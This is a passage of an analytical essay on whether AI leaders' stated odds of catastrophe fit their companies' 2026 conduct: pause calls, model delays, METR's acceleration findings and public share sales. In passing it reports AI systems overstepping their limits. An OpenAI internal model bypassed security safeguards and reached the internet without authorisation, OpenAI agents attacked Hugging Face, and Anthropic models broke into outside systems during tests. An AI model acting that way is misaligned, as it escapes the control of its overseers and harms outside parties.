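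## What AI companies did after stating the odds

Three months after Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, he suggested to Elon Musk that they start a project to build it. In a May 2015 email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

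### Others would build it anyway

Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Altman's "almost definitely not" is close to Sherman Kent's "almost certainly not", so suppose he saw a 93% chance that others would build the technology. Under the decision rule, OpenAI then had to be only slightly more careful than Google to lower the overall risk, as long as its arrival made nobody hurry. That condition stopped holding when ChatGPT's success in late 2022 pushed Google to release a rival chatbot within months.

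Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. He describes the company's purpose as a "Race to the Top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them, and it tries to make careful practices a competitive advantage. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of those practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

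If Amodei is right, Anthropic lowers the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own. That is a better argument than Altman's, because Anthropic does not have to win for it to work. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he admits that the effect is strongest for the company in the lead. That company also speeds up everyone else. If Anthropic's example cut the overall risk by three percentage points and the extra speed added four, Anthropic would have raised the risk by one point, even if everything Amodei says about the recruits is true. Mowshowitz thinks that the standard Anthropic sets is still far too low to justify the speed, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

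In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks earlier, and he announced the company in July. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also reports that he believed the race would go on without him.

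Musk did not contradict himself, because a person can want everyone to stop and still prefer to take part if nobody does. But the six-month pause would have put him at very little disadvantage. xAI released its first model in November 2023, after the pause would have ended, so it would have held back OpenAI and Google while xAI hired staff and bought chips.

The founders all argued that somebody else would build advanced AI anyway, and each new company gave the next founder another reason to think so. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, Amodei's group wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk wanted an alternative to both.

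### Conditions for stopping

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. AI companies have rarely attached a number to a promise to stop, but this one is the probability of a rival's success, not of catastrophe. OpenAI would also decide which rivals were careful.

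In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that much. A share of computing power is a good way to state a safety budget, but outsiders could check this one only by talking to people from the company.

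Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train models that were too dangerous for its safety measures. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise because its leaders thought stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay its work if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

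The new condition follows the decision rule more closely than the old condition did. A company in the lead can slow down without handing the lead to a less careful competitor, so its delay is more likely to lower the risk. But a company that will slow down only when it is ahead has a reason to get ahead.

### The record for 2026

The table lists the main acts of 2026 by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Date | Act | Cost to the company | Reversible? | Depended on others? |
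|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits its Mythos Preview model to chosen organisations | About two months of wider sales | Yes, until June | No |
| August | OpenAI slows development of its Astra model | Time | Yes | No |
| 12 September | Anthropic commits to outside evaluators with employee-like access | Some secrecy | Yes | No |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | None until others agree | Yes | Rivals, governments and China |
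| September | OpenAI delays training its most powerful models | Time | Yes | No |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases a new top model | None, since it earns money | Only partly | No |
| 19 November | Anthropic sells shares to the public | New shareholders to answer to | Hardly | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Yes | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before new models assist capability research | Two weeks per model | Yes | No |
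| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | None until others agree | Yes | Rivals |

The companies made every delay in the table on their own, while the larger slowdowns their leaders called for depended on other people. The steps that brought in money, releasing the new model and selling shares, are the hardest to undo. A company can withdraw a model, but its rivals will already have seen what is possible.

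### From testing to slowing down

In January, according to Semafor, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June, he used *Policy on the AI Exponential* to ask for a law modelled on aircraft regulation. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, loss of control, and the ability to automate AI research. The government could block a dangerous release. He promised "substantial financial backing" for the proposal. He did not ask anyone to slow down, and he thought it was too early for the tougher rules that might suit a technology as dangerous as nuclear material.

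By 12 September Amodei had changed his mind, for two reasons. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time, which he compared to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

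He called this "pacing", meaning that companies would slow the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first on its own, which was to give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This might need government help because some such agreements are legally difficult. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

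Evaluators alone do not slow AI development. They would matter most if companies agreed on a limit, because each company would want proof that the others were keeping to it.

Altman quickly agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the direction. Musk had a business interest on both sides, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Altman later made clear that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

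Some critics saw the call as a way to protect Anthropic's position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in his own company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares, had just made a profit two quarters in a row, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, around a quarter of the world's yearly output. Karpf granted that Amodei's worry might be genuine but did not think the industry should regulate itself.

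A slowdown that kept every company in its present place would benefit the leader most, so the critics are right that Anthropic has an interest in one. That doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. A company that is behind has a similar interest in asking the leader to stop, as Musk did in 2023.

### Are companies free to slow down alone?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that companies were free to slow down on their own. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, also noted that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time. It listed competition, profit, the White House's wish to stay ahead of China and the companies' planned share sales among the reasons they hadn't. Altman partly conceded the point, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait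 for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Sacks is right about what the companies may do, but a sincere leader might still hold out for an agreement because slowing down together could reduce the risk far more than slowing down alone. Suppose the risk of extinction is 25% if every company races, 24.9% if one of them slows down for a year and 15% if they all do. A company that slows down loses a year of sales either way, but the risk falls a hundred times as much if the others join in.

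Even a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk would prevent 8 million expected deaths. A leader who counts everyone's lives would need a stronger reason than lost sales to pass that up. The strongest would be that if one company slows down alone, someone less careful takes the lead and the risk rises.

China is the rival Amodei mentions most often. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, estimated in late 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They conclude that only a global agreement would work. If their estimate is right, American companies could probably have slowed down together for a few months without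 losing their lead.

Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He was arguing for a treaty, which he compared with Cold War limits on missiles, but his reasoning also applies to a short slowdown without one. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason to refuse a delay of a few months, though it is a good reason not to stop for years.

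### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI slowed down before Altman endorsed Amodei's essay. In August it said it would slow work on Astra, its newest model, over cybersecurity concerns. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

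These acts put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because its competitors kept working. But they were responses to specific dangers that any responsible company would have had to deal with, so they are weak evidence of its leaders' views on AI in general. The delay to Astra was also short. By mid-November the research group Epoch AI was already rating an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Postponing the share sale could have been a larger sacrifice, but companies postpone such sales for many reasons, including market conditions and the state of their accounts.

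### Twice as fast

While Amodei was calling for slower progress, Anthropic had been speeding up. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press on 5 November that an outside group, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), had found the company improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. At Anthropic's invitation, its researchers spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying internal data and interviewing staff.

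METR measured progress on "well specified tasks", which a computer can grade. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, and it found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data, that would stop the pace from rising further.

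METR's measure covers the year to October 2026, and only about seven weeks of that year came after Amodei's essay, so the finding does little to support the headline's implication that Anthropic was doing the opposite of what he asked for. It mostly confirms his description of the problem. METR would have to repeat the measurement later to learn whether Anthropic slowed down after September.

METR said that the risk report Anthropic had published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic both set that threshold and decided whether its models had reached it, much as NASA's officials had done with the shuttle's engines.

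Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sound if Anthropic wants to slow the race, but a company that cared only about its profits would have made the same cuts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the findings as a sign that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help, and writes that the laboratories could still choose to stop.

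### November

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any previous model. Ten days later, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record, raising about $81 billion according to the Associated Press.

Neither act broke a promise. Amodei had said in September that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, and the new model was probably well under way by then. But he had also written that Anthropic tried to put prudence before profit, and a company that wanted to slow the race could have withheld its best model for a while, as Anthropic had done in April.

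On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if the safety work had not gone well enough by January. Anthropic meant to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. It moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The delay did not affect models already on sale.

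Anthropic's six-week delay to one stage of work on one model is better evidence of concern than OpenAI's delays, because nothing had gone wrong to force it. But six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, even a complete stop of six weeks would leave it progressing about 1.8 times as fast as before over the whole year.

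The 14-day wait is more original. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The company is trying to slow recursive self-improvement. If a company trained such a model every 90 days, its researchers would continue their research with the previous model for about 16% of the time.

Anthropic wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Its own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. A shorter wait makes sense if the main drawback of waiting is being overtaken by companies that don't. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic hopes others will follow.

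In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence and also wrote that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on these limits.

### Money already promised

The companies' spending plans show that their leaders expect to keep building and selling larger models for several years. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, mostly for data centres and the chips in them. The same month, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

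Such contracts also make slowing down more expensive. Spread evenly, OpenAI's commitments would come to $175 billion a year, or about $20 billion every six weeks. A company that delayed training would still have to pay, though it would not waste all of the money, because it could use the computers to serve customers or run safety experiments. Any estimate of the risk of going ahead should include this pressure to hurry.

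Safety budgets are much harder to find. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean 10% or 40%. The figure of 100 people changing jobs is more concrete, but how large a change that was depends on how many stayed behind.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks this is sometimes true, but says that at other times Anthropic has not done the right thing or has had little choice.

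Anthropic's share offering is the hardest act to reconcile with a wish to go slowly. It gave the company money to expand and many new owners who will want growth. They can't force it to hurry, because the founders kept control of most votes and the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh its mission against profit. But a falling share price would make it harder to keep staff and raise more money.

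### What risk difference would fit?

Amodei and Altman have kept building, called for joint action and taken small precautions in the meantime. A leader would do this if they thought that the overall risk was high, that one company could change it only slightly by stopping, and that an agreement could change it a lot. But a leader who privately thought the risk was tiny could have done the same, since short delays do a company little harm and are popular.

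Amodei's reasons for not waiting longer include the lives AI could save. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The deaths caused by a delay can be used to estimate a rough threshold for how much extinction risk would justify it. About 60 million people die every year. If powerful AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a six-week delay would lead to about 3.5 million more deaths, which equals the expected toll of a 0.04% risk of extinction among the 8 billion people alive today. A one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, equivalent to a risk of about 0.4%.

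So if a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by half a percentage point, it would save more lives than it lost. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could "greatly" reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. His 25% covered more than extinction, but if extinction made up a fifth of it, or 5 percentage points, a year that removed a tenth of that would be enough. By his own account of the risks, a year's wait by the whole industry looks worthwhile, and he has in effect asked for one.

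If Anthropic waited alone, it couldn't delay the cures by much or give the world a whole extra year, because its rivals would keep working. The case for a longer wait therefore depends mostly on what would happen if OpenAI moved ahead. Epoch AI rated the two companies' best models about equal in November, so a delay of several months would probably have given OpenAI the lead.

Whether that would raise the risk is a matter of judgment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which supports the view that Anthropic is more careful. But Anthropic's own models broke into outside systems during tests, and OpenAI delayed its models twice in 2026. If the two companies are about equally careful, it matters little which of them leads, and the argument that Anthropic must keep up is much weaker.

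If Anthropic's safety work is unfinished by January and OpenAI has moved ahead, Amodei will have to choose between his promise to extend the delay and his belief that Anthropic's example is most effective when the company is in the lead.

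## Whether AI leaders' numbers are beliefs, signals or guesses

Observers disagree about why the heads of AI companies state odds of catastrophe and then keep building AI. Some think the numbers are sincere, some think they are a sales pitch, and some think they are guesses too rough to guide anyone. These views can overlap, because a person can sincerely believe a guess that is also good for business.

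### Sincere worry about a race nobody can leave

Amodei's own arguments support the view that leaders' numbers are sincere beliefs. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that "building it too fast is reckless". In January he had called humanity's passage into the age of superhuman AI "both turbulent and inevitable", Axios reported. If it is inevitable, one company's withdrawal would leave the risk roughly unchanged, so a founder could believe in a 25% chance of disaster and see no reason to quit.

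Many of the people who build the systems think the same way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance too fast for people to understand or control. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole field, though a slowdown could cost their own employers money. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

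The weak point is the word "inevitable", which is a forecast too, and the people making it are helping it come true.

### The sales pitch

When Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, Anthropic was weeks from filing to sell shares. Many people took his post for either a blunder or what Axios called "a calculated dose of fear marketing". The better critics don't accuse such speakers of lying. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he sums up the pitch as "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

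Richard Seymour makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he thinks the fear serves a purpose whether or not it is sincere. He writes that "the risk is the justification", because a company can always say that conscientious people must build dangerous technology before worse people do.

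In a discussion reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology news site TechCrunch, suggested that the market might value a company more highly if its models are frightening, because they make the company look advanced. She didn't think every warning was planned marketing. Her colleague Sean O'Kane thought the recent incidents looked too much like real loss of control to be publicity.

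Critics suspect two other motives. One is to limit competition, since governments that consider AI too dangerous for most companies to handle may let only a few large ones build it. The other is to avoid blame. A leader who has told everyone about the risk can later say that people accepted it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirised this with an imaginary prospectus in which management considers the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission."

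On 18 November, ahead of Anthropic's share offering, the Center for AI Safety and other critics signed what they called the MisAnthropic Statement. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The center had also published the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. Other signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement included Nobel and Turing prize winners and Beff Jezos, a leading voice of the movement to speed AI up (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026). People who disagree about whether AI should go faster or slower could therefore agree that Anthropic's words and conduct don't match.

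### Why talk proves little

The critics treat the warnings as what economists call cheap talk, statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker. Cheap talk can be true, and it is useful when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a driver signals a turn. But it is weak evidence of belief when people who don't hold the belief have just as much reason to say it. Costly signals, like the Soviet war preparations that impressed Casey in 1984, are better evidence because people without the belief would seldom make the sacrifices they require.

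Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company head is seriously worried about AI. If 90% of worried leaders would issue a warning, and 80% of unworried ones would too because warnings attract attention, then hearing a warning raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 53%. If 30% of worried leaders would give up a large sum of money for safety and only 3% of unworried ones would, then seeing a leader do so raises the estimate from 50% to 91%.

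Warnings of catastrophe may even have benefited AI companies. The State of AI, a news site, called existential risk "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because it set the company apart as the careful one.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, is the fullest reply to the charge that these numbers are marketing. It points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. LeCun, on the other hand, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

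Alexander is right that AI companies didn't invent the fear to sell their products. But his evidence doesn't refute Serazio or Seymour, who accept that the fear is sincere, because a sincere and widely shared fear can still make good advertising. LeCun's case weakens the idea that an AI company needs to frighten people to raise money.

### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

On the third view, the numbers are guesses, and it hardly matters whether the speakers are sincere. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way to produce such figures. They say that a forecaster can count similar past cases, as car insurers do, or calculate from a trusted theory, as scientists do to estimate the risk of large asteroid strikes from thousands of small ones. Neither is available for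 extinction caused by AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

In the 2022 extinction tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The experts had spent months arguing with one another, so the spread didn't come from haste.

They also show why a good track record doesn't establish that someone's estimates of very small risks are accurate. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event is better than one who also knows it but never goes below 1%, but telling them apart from their results would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. This matters a great deal when choosing between 1% and one in a million. It matters less for a figure like Amodei's, because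 their formula implies that a few hundred forecasts, or a few thousand under the Brier score, would be enough to detect someone who never went below 25% on anything. But a person might exaggerate only about AI, and no number of forecasts on other subjects would reveal that.

Hinton told CNN that people who give odds of AI catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Scribner, but he still gives his own. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, attacked Hinton's 10% to 20% as unscientific. Hinton replied that he wasn't forecasting. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Guardian. Hinton is using a number as Kent's colleagues used "serious possibility". It would be a mistake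 to take his figure literally, as it would be with survey respondents who write 50 to mean "no idea".

A gut feeling can still rule out some estimates. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton told the BBC in September that 10% wasn't a crazy estimate and that 1% would be silly, although nobody knew how to calculate the odds. Believing that the risk is above 1% is enough to justify a lot of caution.

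Narayanan and Kapoor criticize only the use of forecasts in public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. So a company head can't cite their essay as a reason not to form an estimate and act on it. They also think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but by their own argument nobody has the past cases or the theory to support that claim. A government that distrusts all the numbers still has to decide whether to restrict AI, and it will be relying on somebody's hunch either way.

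### Five tests

Observers can check five things about a stated probability that might separate the three readings. The table applies them to three company heads.

| Test | Amodei | Altman | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does he tell every audience the same thing? | 25% on stage, no figure in Anthropic's prospectus | Public post and private email of 2015 fit together | Too little to compare |
| Did the warning come before the business? | Worry from 2013, first well-known figure in 2023 | Warned ten months before co-founding OpenAI | Warned in OpenAI's early years, gave his figure after founding xAI |
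| Does it move with evidence? | His policy did, his figure hardly | No figure to move | No clear change |
| Does he name a risk at which he would stop? | No | No | No |
| Has he paid a cost nobody forced on him? | Yes, modest ones | Delays, mostly after security problems | None known |

Amodei put the danger at 25% at a conference and called it "very small", given the right choices, in an essay. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played the danger down, though it should have contained the most alarming version if the company were using the danger to sell itself. Coxon describes executives who sound more frightened in private. Both accounts count against the charge that the warnings are marketing, but they also suggest that Anthropic adjusts its tone to its audience.

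The larger mismatch is between Amodei's stated caution and Anthropic's plans. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making it the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A leader could honestly want everyone to slow down and still plan to compete if others won't, but investors are funding the plan to compete.

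In a private email in May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, which matches what Altman wrote in public that year. But Musk feared AI and had money to spend, so Altman had a reason to sound worried even in private.

The best evidence that these leaders didn't make up their fears to sell a product is how early they voiced them. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology, in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an employee at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety, according to Alexander. These early statements don't include his estimate of 10% to 25%, which dates from two years after he founded Anthropic, so they support the sincerity of his fear but not the figure.

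Altman's record is less convincing because he proposed the project that became OpenAI only three months after his warning.

An estimate based on evidence should change when the evidence does. Amodei changed his views on slowing down in 2026, citing the speed of progress and the attack on Hugging Face, but he didn't publish a new probability. Hinton doesn't run a company, but his case is more revealing. He told the BBC that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. That should have raised his odds for the next three decades considerably, unless he had also become more hopeful about controlling AI. Yet he gave 10% to 20% in 2024 and again in October 2026. His figure for 2023 was about 10% in one account and between 10% and 50% in Alexander's. He seems to have chosen the number to express seriousness, as he says he did.

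None of the three company heads is known to have named a probability of catastrophe at which he would stop, as Compton reportedly did with three in a million. That doesn't show whether their numbers are beliefs, signals or guesses, because a leader might set no limit in any of these cases. One who used the number to sell wouldn't want a limit, and one who was guessing couldn't measure the risk against it. One who believed his number, and also believed that others would carry on without him, would care only about how much his own company changed the risk, so a limit on the total wouldn't help him decide. He could still name a different condition, such as stopping if Anthropic turned out to be adding to the risk, and say who would judge whether it had been met.

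Anthropic has made real commercial sacrifices. It delayed its next model by six weeks although no incident had occurred. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A company that cared only about sales would probably have given in. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will lose money for a principle, although the principle in this case wasn't about extinction.

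The people who left have sent the clearest costly signals. Alexander says that Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Their departures are strong evidence that some insiders believe the warnings, but weaker evidence about the leaders who stayed, who have more to lose and may think, as Amodei does, that staying makes AI safer.

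Together, the tests make it unlikely that Amodei's warnings are insincere, but they give no reason to trust his exact numbers. They can't settle Seymour's charge, because someone who sincerely believes a convenient argument will pass any test of sincerity.

### Don't companies have to warn investors?

A sceptic can object that Anthropic's warning to investors proves nothing, because the law requires every company to list its risks. Mills answers that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". The length of its risk section is less remarkable, because the quantum computing company Quantinuum, whose products are not considered a threat to human survival, had one 72% as long.

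The State of AI argues the opposite, that a prospectus finally gave the talk legal consequences, because the company can be held liable for what it tells investors. But liability mostly discourages understating a danger, since shareholders sue over dangers a company left out or played down and seldom over ones it exaggerated. After Hubinger's post had spread around the world, leaving extinction out would have been the risky choice for Anthropic's lawyers. The prospectus would probably have included the warning whether Amodei put the odds at 25% or at one in 10,000.

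The objection therefore defeats the use of the sentence about existential risk as proof of belief, and it also counts against calling the sentence marketing. The admissions specific to Anthropic are more informative. The company told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. A lawyer couldn't have copied that warning from another company's filing. If OpenAI eventually files a prospectus, comparing it with Anthropic's would help show which warnings are routine.

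### Reading Amodei's 25%

At a conference in Washington in September 2025, an Axios journalist asked Amodei for a number, which he didn't like giving. He gave the odds of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction, and specified no period or condition. He spoke before the outcome was known, and before the fast progress and the attack on Hugging Face that changed his mind about slowing down. Axios recorded his answer, so its wording is more reliable than that of Kennedy's estimate.

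The figure also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from a research centre at Georgetown University, splits an estimate into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, adding up to 100%. Someone who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety gives a probability of 25%. So does someone who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and otherwise ignorant, because the evidence they do have favours safety by three to one. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Amodei's view that the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make suggests that a good deal of his estimate is ignorance.

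Even if the 25% were precise, it would only be the risk with Anthropic in the race, and whether Anthropic should stay depends on how that compares with the risk if it left. Suppose there is a 95% chance that rivals would build equally powerful AI if Anthropic withdrew. Staying then lowers the risk only if the rivals' AI would go really badly more than about 26% of the time, so the rivals would need to be only slightly more dangerous than the present field. If Anthropic's withdrawal helped bring about an agreement that cut the chance of rivals building it to 70%, the threshold would rise to about 36%, and Amodei's case for staying would be much harder to make.

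Amodei's September 2025 answer does not include the chance that rivals would succeed or how dangerous they would be. His later statement that he meant Anthropic to lower the overall risk implies that he sees the risk as lower with Anthropic than without it, but does not include by how much.
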